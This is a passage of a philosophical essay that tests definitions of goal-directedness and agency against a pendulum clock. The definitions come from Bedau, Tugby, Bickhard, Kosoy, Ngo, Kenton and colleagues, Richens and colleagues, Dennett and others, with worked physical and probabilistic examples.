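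A stricter condition requires the restoring forces to be coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and the magnet do not work together. But Bedau points out that it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond only to the water in the blood and not to each other, and that some complex systems without goals would still meet it. The clock fails the condition for the same reason, since friction and the impulse both depend on the pendulum's motion but neither responds to the other.

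Another proposal is that a system has a goal only if its corrections are independent of the disturbances. A marble does not meet this condition, because the laws of motion fix the force that returns it once we know how far it has moved. A clock does not meet it either, since friction takes more energy from a wide swing of the pendulum than from a narrow one. But the proposal also excludes most things that do have goals, because a persistent system is one whose corrections match the disturbances.

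Nagel replied that disturbance and correction may match as long as the system itself produces the match. His example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine near a set speed. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. If the engine runs too fast, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any arm position. So the connection between the two comes from the way the engineer joined the parts, not from a law of nature alone.

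Bedau replies that the marble passes this test too. If someone breaks the bowl or slices off its sides, the marble no longer returns, so the balance of forces also depends on the structure of the system.

Removing the escapement from a clock is the counterpart of disconnecting the governor from an engine. The weight then falls, the pendulum gradually stops, and nothing returns its swing to 3 degrees. The comparison is not exact, because the arms of a disconnected governor no longer respond to the engine's speed at all, while a pendulum without an escapement still loses more energy on a wide swing than on a narrow one. Friction has this effect in any pendulum, so the clockmaker had to arrange the supply of energy but not the way the loss grows with the swing.

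The last proposal is that the causal path from disturbance to correction must not be simple and direct. This excludes the marble and includes woodpeckers, guided missiles and kidneys. Bedau builds a counterexample by adding to his pendulum until two pendulums hang one below the other in a chamber without gravity, over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the length of a rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal path is now extremely indirect, but the pendulums have no more of a goal than before.

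A clock does not seem indirect enough to pass, because its recovery from a disturbance depends on friction, which acts on the pendulum directly. The clock may look indirect because energy travels from the weight through several gears and the anchor before it reaches the pendulum, but the energy takes this route whether or not there is anything to correct.

| Condition | Marble in a bowl | Water in the blood | Escapement clock |
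|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent variables | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Two independent restoring forces | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Coordinated restoring forces | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Corrections independent of disturbances | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Independent, apart from what the system brings about | Passes | Passes | Passes in part |
| Indirect connection | Fails | Passes | Fails |

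The clock gets the same result as the kidneys and muscles on four of the six conditions, and nearly the same on a fifth. Only the requirement of an indirect connection clearly separates the clock from the kidneys and muscles, and the pendulums over the electromagnet meet that requirement and have no goal. Tugby mentions a further suggestion, that a goal-directed system needs distinct parts that contribute in different ways. This also excludes the marble, which is the same all the way through, but not the clock.

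### Defining a goal by what would happen

Okasha thinks that such attempts have failed. He argues that no version can exclude the marble, pick out a single goal, and allow for goals a system never reaches. For example, a homing missile that follows a decoy still has a target, and a cat crouching at a mousehole is after a mouse even if none comes out.

One remedy is to define the cat's goal by the fact that it would have caught a mouse if one had come out. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, argues that such definitions have the same problem as defining dispositions, such as fragility, by what a thing would do if struck. The problem also arises for a clock when we say that it tends to recover if and only if its swing would return to 3 degrees after a push.

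A clock could also have a device that jams the anchor the instant anything touches the pendulum. Until something does, the clock has its usual tendency to recover, but its swing would not return after a push. The philosopher C. B. Martin's original example was a live wire with a device that cuts the power as soon as a conductor touches the wire. In Tugby's version, the cat's owner offers it salmon the moment the mouse appears.

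David Lewis proposed adding the condition that the thing keeps the internal properties its disposition depends on. This deals with the jammed anchor but not with interference from outside, since a bystander could catch the pendulum after every push without altering any part of the clock. The usual example of such interference is a pile of uranium that would start a chain reaction if boron rods did not absorb the radiation.

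The definition can also include too much. If an attendant reset a frictionless pendulum's swing to 3 degrees whenever someone disturbed it, the swing would return after a push, but the pendulum itself would have no tendency to recover. Lewis described a similar case, a foam dish that is not fragile but would break if struck, because a man who hates the noise it makes would tear it apart.

Saying that the swing returns unless an obstacle prevents it makes the definition empty if an obstacle is anything that prevents the return, and nobody can list every possible obstacle in advance. This is less of a problem for the clock than for the cat, because we can describe the main conditions for a clock's recovery in physical terms, such as an intact anchor, a raised weight and a swing between 2 and 8 degrees. We may need to know what the cat is pursuing before we can say what counts as an obstacle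 for it.

Flint's definition, by contrast, applies to whole systems, and the pendulum and attendant together do converge on 3 degrees. But this leaves open whether the pendulum itself has a goal.

Tugby suggests reversing the explanation, so that being goal-directed is a real property of a system, a power directed at some outcome, and this power makes the statements about what would happen true. A cat can then have a goal that it never reaches, just as a glass can be fragile and never break. He leaves open how plastic and persistent a power has to be, and notes that with a low threshold most or even all powers might count as goal-directed. The clock's tendency to recover could then count too, so the proposal is better at explaining failed goals than at distinguishing clocks from cats.

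### Recovery that is good for something

Bedau concludes that a system that returns to equilibrium has a goal only if returning is of value for something. He asks us to imagine an animal with an organ that works like a marble in a bowl and helps it keep its balance. Crayfish have something similar, a small sac containing grains of sand that press on sensitive hairs. People might also use a marble in a bowl to test how steady a surface is. The marble moves as it always did, but it now has a function and belongs to a larger system with a goal.

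A system has a goal only if something benefits, and only a thing with interests of its own can benefit. A plant needs water, and water is good for it. The whirlpool in an emptying bath also needs water, but nothing is good or bad for it because it has no interests. The size and complexity of the larger system don't matter. Bedau points out that a solar system with many planets, moons and comets could contain a simple equilibrium system without either of them having a goal.

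A clock in use meets this requirement, or at least the clock and its user do together, but an oscillator that nobody uses does not. Suppose two electronic circuits both follow the van der Pol equation with μ = 0.1. One is part of a radio transmitter. The other formed by accident in a badly built amplifier, where stray coupling feeds some of the output back to the input and causes oscillation at a frequency too high to hear. Both recover equally well from a disturbance, but on this view only the one in the transmitter contributes to a goal.

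In a note, Bedau allows that even without a real benefit, it may be enough if a suitable person believed or intended that the system would be of value. A clock that keeps running for a few days after its owner dies therefore does not lose its goal as soon as the owner dies. A clock that has never helped anyone could also have a goal, if its maker meant it to be useful.

Some philosophers will object that this brings value into what should be a factual question. Bedau replies that the kind of value he means is mostly uncontroversial, since biologists can find out whether water makes a plant healthier. It is harder to say what value contributes when the beneficiary already has goals. If a host leaves a bottle of wine to reach room temperature before dinner, its temperature is plastic and persistent, and the result is good for the guests. But the goal seems to be the host's, and the wine only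 helps to achieve it. The same could be true of a clock and its user. Bedau treats value as necessary but not sufficient, so he can agree that the wine has no goal of its own, but he then needs a further condition to determine what does.

Value may not be necessary either. Tugby reports Rosenblueth and Wiener's observation that a weapon might, contrary to its designer's intentions, be organized to kill innocent victims. Suppose a wiring fault makes a homing torpedo chase the ship that fired it. Nobody benefits, and although its makers intended the torpedo to be useful, they did not intend this target. If value is necessary, the torpedo is not pursuing the ship, which seems implausible because it follows that ship as persistently as it would have followed the enemy.

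### Why a flame ranks above a clock

Bedau does not explain why plants have interests and whirlpools do not, because he thinks this would take a whole theory of value. One possible explanation is that living things do work that keeps them existing. The philosopher Mark Bickhard develops this idea by comparing a candle flame with systems that can change what they do.

A candle flame helps maintain the conditions it needs to burn. Its heat melts the wax and vaporizes it into fuel, and the hot gas rises and draws in fresh air. Burning a gram of wax releases roughly 45 kilojoules, while melting and vaporizing the next gram takes only one or two. Bickhard holds that whatever helps keep such a process going has a function for it. But the flame has only one way to keep itself going, so when the wax runs low, it burns as before until it goes out. A bacterium can switch between two ways, swimming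 on while the concentration of sugar rises and tumbling into a new direction when it falls.

By this standard, a clock ranks below a flame. Running lowers the weight that drives a clock and wears out its gears. *A process-based model for an interactive ontology* (Campbell, 2008) distinguishes energy wells, which are stable arrangements that last unless enough energy disrupts them, from things far from equilibrium, which last only by interacting with their surroundings. A clock's brass wheels are energy wells, so they survive when the clock stops, and someone can start it again a year later. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, in a passage quoted by the writer Iain McGilchrist, observed that nobody can stop a flame, examine its parts and start it again, as one can with a machine.

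The difference is smaller if we compare the flame with the swing instead of the whole clock. Each swing releases a tooth, which supplies energy for the next swing, so the swing also maintains a condition it needs to continue. If its amplitude falls below 2 degrees, it can no longer do this and dies away, much as a flame goes out when it is too cool to vaporize wax. Both also depend on parts they do not make, such as the anchor and the wick. The flame still maintains more of its own conditions, because it produces its own vapor and draft, while the swing only releases energy that somebody stored by winding the clock.

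The same things can therefore rank in opposite orders by self-maintenance and by value. A fire in an empty warehouse keeps itself going but is good for nobody, while a kitchen clock is useful to the household even though it does little to keep itself going. The fire ranks higher by Bickhard's standard, but by Bedau's the clock, together with the people who use it, would presumably qualify and the fire would not.

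It is odd for a theory of goals to rank flames so high. *Living systems*, a paper on what makes organisms autonomous, begins by noting that we do not say a candle flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself. Bickhard can agree that the flame is only a first step and that switching between means is what matters. But a clock can also switch between means. Suppose it has a motor that winds it and a switch that turns the motor on only when the weight is low. The clock then maintains one of the conditions for its own running, and only when necessary. Yet it seems hardly more purposeful than a clock that someone winds by hand.

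Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, set a stricter standard for functions. The system has to maintain itself through different parts whose effects form a closed organization, so that each part helps to maintain the others and depends on them. For example, the heart supplies the liver with blood, and the liver helps to keep the heart's tissue alive. A flame has no distinct parts of this kind. A clock has many distinct parts, but no wheel makes or repairs another, even if a motor lifts the weight.

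### How an action has to end

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, use this kind of mutual dependence to explain how agents can fail. If a goal were simply an attractor, they argue, an agent could never fail, because wherever it ended up would count as its goal. The main goal of every living thing would then be to die, and by the same reasoning the main goal of a clock would be to run down.

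They still treat a goal as an attractor, but a temporary one. It forms within an animal's whole network of habits and skills, and it changes or disappears once the animal reaches it. They compare this to a ball rolling on an elastic sheet, which bends under the ball and so alters the path ahead. A clock's loop, by contrast, is the same after an hour of running, apart from the effects of a little wear.

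Barandiaran and Rama also require that behavior with a goal start in a way that depends on the goal. Along the way, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances and switch methods if something blocks the current one. After succeeding, it should move on to something else. After failing, it should try again in a way that takes account of the failure, or give up and turn to another goal. Their example is a party guest who wants ginger ale, finds none in the refrigerator or the pantry, tries a shop, and finally gets some at a café.

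The clock can compensate for a push, but it has no alternative method. Once its swing has returned to 3 degrees, it runs exactly as before. If a push leaves the swing below 2 degrees, the clock stops, and nothing in it responds to the failure. Barandiaran and Rama exclude blind repetition in general, such as a faulty washing machine that keeps repeating the same program. A flame does no better on most of these points, so both lack goals on this account, even though the flame does more to maintain itself.

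The requirement about success suits tasks that an agent can finish. It suits a child who wants to keep a playground swing at a set height less well, since the child succeeds by carrying on. Barandiaran and Rama allow repetition when the goal itself needs it, as when someone knocks several times on a door, but the knocking still ends when someone answers.

### Targets without self-maintenance

Some artefacts pursue a target without maintaining themselves. A homing missile corrects its course and destroys itself if it succeeds. The slave pendulum in a Shortt clock corrects its timing whenever it falls behind the master, but the correction neither repairs nor powers it. Both seem closer to having a goal than a candle flame does, even though the flame maintains itself.

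Barandiaran and Rama would say that the goal belongs to the designers, because a machine's failure has no consequences for the machine. This works well for an ordinary clock, where the right time matters only to people, but less well for the torpedo that chases its own ship, because the designers did not give it that target.

Living things can also have goals that do not help them survive. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) accept that self-sacrifice is such a goal, but add that one could point to the survival of the colony instead. But if the bee's goal can depend on what keeps the colony going, a clock's goal could depend on what keeps a household going, since the clock helps people get to work on time and they wind it and have it repaired.

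Hill and colleagues look for the possibility of a mistake rather than for survival. Platelets in the blood start a clot when they touch a particular sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein exposed when a blood vessel tears. The sequence is a reliable sign of an injury but not the injury itself, so the response can go wrong, and a clot that forms when it should not can block an artery. An escapement responds to the position of the pendulum, which is not a sign of anything else the clock has to deal with, so even when the clock shows the wrong time, its escapement has not mistaken one thing for another.

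## The view that agents adapt, learn or compute

A pendulum clock's swing recovers from a push, but the clock doesn't learn to keep better time. If it runs slow, it will keep running slow however often its owner corrects the hands. Several researchers think this is what separates a clock from an agent, though they disagree about what a clock would need to count as an agent. It might have to learn, plan, or act differently when its actions start to have different effects.

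### Finding out which world one is in

In a review of Flint's essay, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy wrote that agency is optimization plus learning. An agent in this sense can steer any world in a class of possible worlds towards an outcome, without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Kosoy sees the same idea behind the theory of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards.

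Kosoy gives a practical reason for requiring learning. Without that condition, anyone studying the risks from optimization would have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, because it optimizes for higher temperatures. These dangers need very different remedies from the dangers of powerful AI.

A clock fails the condition if its target is the right time. Gravity is about 0.5% weaker at the equator than at the poles, so a pendulum clock that keeps perfect time at the North Pole would lose nearly four minutes a day at the equator. Its swing would settle as usual, but the clock would not correct the error.

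Suppose we add a device to the pendulum clock that receives a time signal every hour and sets the hands right. It also raises or lowers the bob by enough to cut the next hour's error by 20%. At the equator the clock loses 9.5 seconds in the first hour, 7.6 in the second, and less than a tenth of a second in the 22nd. If the signal then fails, the clock still keeps nearly the right time, whereas a clock whose signal corrects only the hands would go back to losing four minutes a day. The clock with the adjusted bob has learned one number about its location, and it would learn a different number on a mountain.

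Taken literally, Kosoy's formula makes this clock an agent, which seems too broad. One can reply that the clock's possible worlds differ in only one respect, while a person can manage in worlds that differ in thousands. Agency then comes in degrees, as optimization does for Flint, and we still have to decide how wide the class of worlds must be. But this ranking is more sensible than the one based on counting bits. The metal bar and the ordinary clock come last because they learn nothing, and the clock with the adjustable bob comes just above them.

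It is also hard to say what makes two worlds different. A clock's swing returns to 3 degrees from many starting widths, though the clock has no input that specifies the starting width. If each starting width counted as a separate world, an ordinary clock would pass the test. Kosoy presumably means worlds that follow different rules, not one world in different states. But if we describe the whole physical system, as Flint recommends, the strength of gravity at the clock's location is part of the state. Kosoy acknowledges a version of this problem, writing that the main difficulty in understanding agents that are part of their world is to define learning without an artificial split between agent and world.

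In some worlds, the device also can't recover from its first mistake. If raising the bob too far jammed the clock permanently, the device could never use what it had learned. Kosoy mentions such traps in a footnote and sets them aside.

### Rules that change with use

A more formal condition of this kind comes from Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They sort systems into three classes:

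- **Class I** systems react to the present input and have no memory.
- **Class II** systems have an internal state, so their response also depends on past inputs, but the rule that produces the response is fixed.
- **Class III** systems have a rule that itself changes as a result of what the system has done.

According to Kagan and colleagues, belonging to Class III is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be an agent.

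An ordinary clock seems to belong to Class II under these definitions. Its pendulum responds differently to a second push if the first has not worn off, so it has a kind of memory, but the same equation describes its recovery every time. The thermostat is harder to place because Kagan and colleagues list the classical on/off thermostat under Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat under Class II, although a bang-bang controller also switches fully on or fully off.

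Their example of Class III is a simulated electrical component that adjusts its own sensitivity. It is based on the memristor, whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. When they fed an ordinary memristor a signal of steadily rising frequency, the strength of its response settled to a constant. The self-adjusting version became more sensitive as the test went on.

An old clock can meet the same condition by wearing out. Running wears its bearings, which increases friction and changes how quickly the pendulum recovers from a push. The clock's own activity has changed the rule by which it responds, so it belongs to Class III. This doesn't contradict Kagan and colleagues, who offer only a necessary condition, but it means the condition can't exclude clocks.

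*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection, that whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in its behavior an observer counts. A program that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any response to input counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts. Similarly, fixed equations govern how the self-adjusting memristor's sensitivity changes. If we treat the sensitivity as part of its state, its rule never changes and it drops to Class II. Kagan and colleagues reply that a view like this makes agency a matter of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

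Researchers also disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig treat it as a standard example of the most basic kind of agent, according to *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), which itself adopts a stricter definition. Under the scoring scheme in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a thermostat is not an agent, because it compares the temperature with its setting but does not assess how much the difference matters. A clock would presumably score lower, since its escapement doesn't compare anything with a setting.

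### Planning inside the system

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, suggested that Flint define optimization by what a system computes rather than by outcomes. Flicking a switch is a tiny change, but it can turn a powerful AI into a machine that optimizes nothing. Ngo argued that we can't usefully measure the size of such disturbances unless we already know which part of the system does the optimizing. As a first attempt, he proposed that an agent is an optimizer if it plans towards a goal using abstractions, which are simplified descriptions of the world.

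A clock's gears compute minutes and hours from a count of seconds, dividing by 60 and then by 12. But the result has no effect on the pendulum, and nothing in the clock compares possible swings before the escapement pushes. The clock therefore does not plan, so Ngo's proposal excludes it.

The proposal can also include things that Flint's definition leaves out. One reader of the essay described a program that finds the minimum of a function by algebra. Given the function from Flint's square-root example, it would set the slope to zero, solve the equation, and print √2. If someone overwrites a number halfway through, the program prints a wrong answer and has no tendency to recover. It still seems to be optimizing because of the computation it performs. It is less clear whether solving an equation counts as planning.

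Flint welcomed Ngo's idea and asked to hear more, but had said earlier in the same exchange that a definition should pick out systems that "get back on track" after a push. Planning doesn't guarantee this, since someone can make an excellent plan and abandon it at the first setback.

Ngo recognized that evolution is a problem for the proposal, because natural selection has produced eyes and wings without planning anything. Ngo thought the definition would probably have to be broader to include it. The definition could count trial and error as well as planning, since natural selection acts on many variants and only some survive. A clock would still fail, because its operation involves no trial and error. But a box of gravel in the back of a truck might pass, since shaking produces many arrangements of the stones and the tightly packed ones last longest. The definition would need a further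 condition to exclude the gravel, and Ngo did not claim that it was complete.

Even a complete definition might be difficult to apply. We can take a clock apart and see that it contains no plan, but planning inside a large neural network would be much harder to recognize.

### When actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they act, if their actions influenced the world differently. Applying this test doesn't require recognizing a plan. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit meets the definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

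Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so when the mouse sets off in one direction it slips and goes the other way a quarter of the time. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand square. If the mouse sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If the mouse sets off to the left, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.3. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, the probabilities for left and right swap. After enough trials to notice the change, the mouse will start going left.

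Kenton and colleagues make this precise by distinguishing ordinary variables, such as the direction the mouse takes, from mechanisms, which determine how each variable depends on the others. The mouse's rule for choosing a direction is a mechanism, and so are the odds of where the cheese is and the slipperiness of the ice. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the mouse's rule changes. The experimenter then repeats the check with the mouse's choice cut off from everything it affects. If the choice is a real decision, the rule should now stop changing, because the choice no longer makes any difference.

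A similar check distinguishes what the mouse wants from the means of getting it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

We can try the first check on a clock by changing what the escapement's push does. Lengthening a one-meter pendulum by a centimeter makes the clock lose about seven minutes a day, but the escapement still pushes at the same point in each swing. Reversing the push has a more dramatic effect. Suppose someone adds a linkage that turns each push against the pendulum's motion, so that it removes as much energy as it used to supply. The energy equation becomes

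E(next) = E − 2πE/Q − ΔE.

The pendulum needs at least 44% of its normal energy to release a tooth. If Q = 1000 and it starts at its normal width of swing, its energy falls below that level after about 52 periods, or less than two minutes. Until then, the escapement keeps giving the push that is stopping the clock, whereas a child who found that pumping a playground swing slowed it down would soon try something else.

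So a clock is not an agent by this test. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat, which would keep switching as before if someone converted its heater into a cooler. But they add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same goes for a trained AI system that no longer learns. It will not adapt if its actions have new consequences, but the training process would have produced a different system if it had included those consequences. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its definition of agency on this one, similarly treats a thermostat's model of its surroundings as implicit in its design.

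A clockmaker who knew about the longer pendulum would have cut the gears differently, so a clock and its maker, taken together, pass the test of adapting. A bottle cap and its maker also pass, because the maker would have made a wider cap for a wider bottle. Including the maker explains why a clock seems to have a purpose, but it doesn't separate clocks from other useful objects.

The test also assumes that we know how to inform the system of a change. With people this is easy, because we can tell them. If an unfamiliar system fails to respond, it may be unable to adapt, or the information may not have reached it.

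MacDermott, who also worked on *Discovering Agents*, has since criticized its method. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone has to label each variable by hand as ordinary or as a mechanism, and that the method only gives a yes or no. Kenton and colleagues themselves accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes.

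### A pendulum that corrects for temperature

Some clocks seem to adapt. A plain steel pendulum loses time in warm weather. The gridiron pendulum avoids this by hanging the bob from a frame of steel and brass rods, arranged so that the steel lowers the bob as it expands and the brass raises it.

Brass expands by about 19 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, and steel by about 12. The bob stays one meter below the pivot if the steel is one meter longer in total than the brass and both expand by the same amount. This takes about 2.71 meters of steel and 1.71 meters of brass, which the clockmaker divides among several shorter rods side by side. If the room warms by 10 degrees, the steel lowers the bob by 0.33 millimeters and the brass raises it by the same amount.

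To apply the test of Kenton and colleagues, we change the effect of the correction. Suppose someone replaces the steel with Invar, an alloy that expands by only about one millionth per degree. The brass still raises the bob in warm weather, but the Invar lowers it very little, so the clock gains about 1.3 seconds a day for each degree of warming, more than twice the error of a plain steel pendulum. If the brass were an agent keeping the clock on time, it would stop expanding, but it expands as before.

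Someone might object that we changed the wrong thing. Temperature alters how the pendulum behaves, so perhaps it should count as a mechanism, and the brass does respond to it. Even then, the second check excludes the pendulum, because the brass rods still lengthen with heat after we detach them from the bob, even though their length no longer affects the clock. The clockmaker foresaw one kind of change and built in one response to it, which happens whether or not it helps.

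The clock that learned the strength of gravity does somewhat better, because it adjusts its bob in response to the error it observes. If its adjusting screw had a finer thread, each adjustment would remove less of the error, but the clock would still eventually correct it. If someone reversed the thread, every adjustment would increase the error, and the clock would never switch to turning the screw the other way. The clock can adapt to some changes in what its actions do but not to others, and a yes-or-no test cannot capture this partial ability.

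### Resetting a metronome

Retargetability, Flint's measure of how easily a small change gives a system a new target, separates a clock from a robot less clearly than it first seems to. Flint commented that a robot that can move a vase around can put it somewhere else if we write a new latitude and longitude into its memory. A clock has no such memory, but a metronome has an equivalent.

The pendulum of a wind-up metronome has a heavy weight below its pivot and a lighter weight that slides along the rod above. Sliding the lighter weight up slows the tempo. If the lower weight has mass M and hangs a distance a below the pivot, and the upper weight has mass m and sits a distance r above it, then for small swings and a light rod

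ticks per minute = (60/π) √[g(Ma − mr)/(Ma² + mr²)],

where g is the strength of gravity. Suppose the lower weight is five times as heavy as the upper one and hangs 3 centimeters below the pivot. With the upper weight 5 centimeters above the pivot, the metronome ticks about 226 times a minute. At 10 centimeters it ticks 111 times.

Moving a metronome's sliding weight a short distance can halve its tempo, and the metronome keeps the new tempo as reliably as it kept the old one. After a push, it may take about the same number of swings to recover, and so about twice as long. The metronome is therefore highly retargetable, with a range of target tempos printed on the front. Anyone who wants to exclude metronomes needs a further condition. Requiring more targets would not help much, because a person can set the weight to as many positions as they can tell apart.

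Kenton and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that this property can identify agents. Changing almost any variable in a causal model changes the outcome. In a clock, for example, a heavier driving weight widens the swing, turning the nut under the bob changes the rate, and a different gear changes how fast the hands move. Krakovna and Kumar's definition of retargetability for patterns in the Game of Life also depends on how small a change has to be.

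Perhaps what matters is the kind of change needed to make a system behave differently. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, the biologist Michael Levin ranks systems this way on an "axis of persuadability". Mechanical clocks are at the bottom, because one has to alter their parts. Above them are simple regulating circuits, where one can change a setting that encodes the goal, and then animals, which respond to signals and training. People are at the top, because a good argument can change what they value and plan to do.

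The metronome is hard to assign to either of the first two levels of Levin's scale. Sliding its weight alters the mechanism, as adjusting a clock does, but takes no more effort than turning a thermostat's dial. However, a thermostat compares the room's temperature with the dial setting, while nothing in a metronome compares the tempo with the position of the weight. The weight is part of the pendulum that produces the tempo. The metronome therefore seems closer to the clock.

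The scale measures how others can influence a system, which is not quite the same as whether the system has goals. A fanatic whom no argument can persuade still has goals, perhaps held more firmly than most people's. A metronome app that responds to the words "ninety beats a minute" has received a message but not a reason. We would have to know how the app processes that message to place it below a person on the scale.

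### What success at many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model of its environment. They define a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the transition probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can see the current state. The agent must have at least two actions. It takes a goal as an input and chooses actions based on that goal and what has happened so far. A goal can consist of several steps in order and can offer alternatives. For every goal of up to n steps, where n is more than 1, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the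 best possible chance.

If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, one can then work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an agent that handles goals of 101 steps with δ = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 is estimated with an error of at most 0.075. For goals of 1,001 steps, the bound falls to 0.024.

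In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.7 and the agent has to try it ten times. One goal is to succeed at most r times, and the other is to succeed more than r times. The agent's first move shows which goal it is pursuing. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so a perfect agent switches goals when r goes from 6 to 7. Someone who sees only the switch can conclude that the probability is about 0.7.

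Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to a clock, because we can't give a clock a goal. The escapement pushes at the same point in the swing whatever we want from the clock, so there are no choices to compare. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a clock has a world model. We can give a metronome a kind of goal by moving its sliding weight, but only a single tempo at a time, not a sequence such as 90 ticks a minute followed by 120. A second theorem covers agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Even if such an agent is perfect, we can't learn anything definite about the probabilities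 from its choices.

The main theorem gives some support to both Kosoy and Ngo, since it connects success at many tasks with something inside the agent. But Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Later work makes this gap easier to see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, if δ is less than one half. An agent can achieve the goals in this proof by choosing its first action carefully and then moving at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach every state it needs. It only has to work out which of the two goals is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

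An older result, the good regulator theorem, seems to apply to clocks more directly. People often quote it as showing that anything that controls a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller always responds to the same state in the same way. The response could be the same in every state, so a device that did one thing forever would count as a model of its surroundings.

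A clock contains some information about the world. A pendulum with a two-second period must be about 99.4 centimeters long where gravity is 9.81 meters per second squared, so an engineer could calculate local gravity from the length of a well-regulated pendulum. But the length is right only because someone compared the clock with a better one and turned the nut under the bob until the two kept the same time.

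## The view that goals belong to the best explanation of a system

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) holds that if people can make many reliable predictions about a thing's behavior by crediting it with beliefs and desires, it really has them. Whether a clock has a goal then depends on whether talk of goals helps anyone to predict its behavior, whereas tests for learning and planning look for a feature of the clock itself.

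### Three ways to predict an alarm clock

Dennett distinguishes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do using its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume the thing will work as its designer intended. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

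An alarm clock is one of Dennett's examples of the design stance. Almost anyone can tell from looking at one when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight. To predict it more exactly, we might have to learn how the gears fit together, but we could still ignore what metal they are made of. We need the physical stance only when something stops the clock from working as designed, such as being filled with liquid helium.

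None of this requires us to suppose that the clock wants to wake anyone. Saying that it wants to ring at seven and believes it is now six doesn't help us predict when it will ring, because we would infer both from the alarm setting and the hands, which are already enough to predict that it will ring in an hour. Supposing that it wants to wake its owner can also lead to wrong predictions. If the owner has been up since five, an agent that wanted this would have no reason to ring, but the clock still rings at seven.

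Dennett applies the intentional stance widely, including to clams, chess computers and thermostats, and recalls an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests when an explanation in terms of goals is worth having. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different things it senses. These activities share the goal of getting food, but physiology is unlikely to reveal a feature that they share and the rest of the animal's behavior lacks.

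In the same way, the blueprint connects everything that Flint's builders do, from mixing mortar to replacing a missing wall. A clock recovers from every push through the same friction and impulses, and one equation already covers both wide and narrow swings, so a goal would connect nothing further.

### Comparing the two descriptions by Bayes' rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A device follows a rule that gives the probability of each output, given what has happened so far. An agent has a goal and usually picks one of the actions that serve it best. The observer begins by giving the two kinds equal probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds after watching the system are

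P(agent) / P(device) = P(behavior, if an agent) / P(behavior, if a device).

Each side averages over many particular rules or goals. In the most general version, a rule or goal that takes ℓ bits to describe has weight 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves its weight. A description does well if it is short and makes the observed behavior likely.

Orseau and colleagues first apply this idea informally to a stone, a thermostat and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. For the thermostat, the mechanical description "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". A mechanical description of AlphaGo's neural network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

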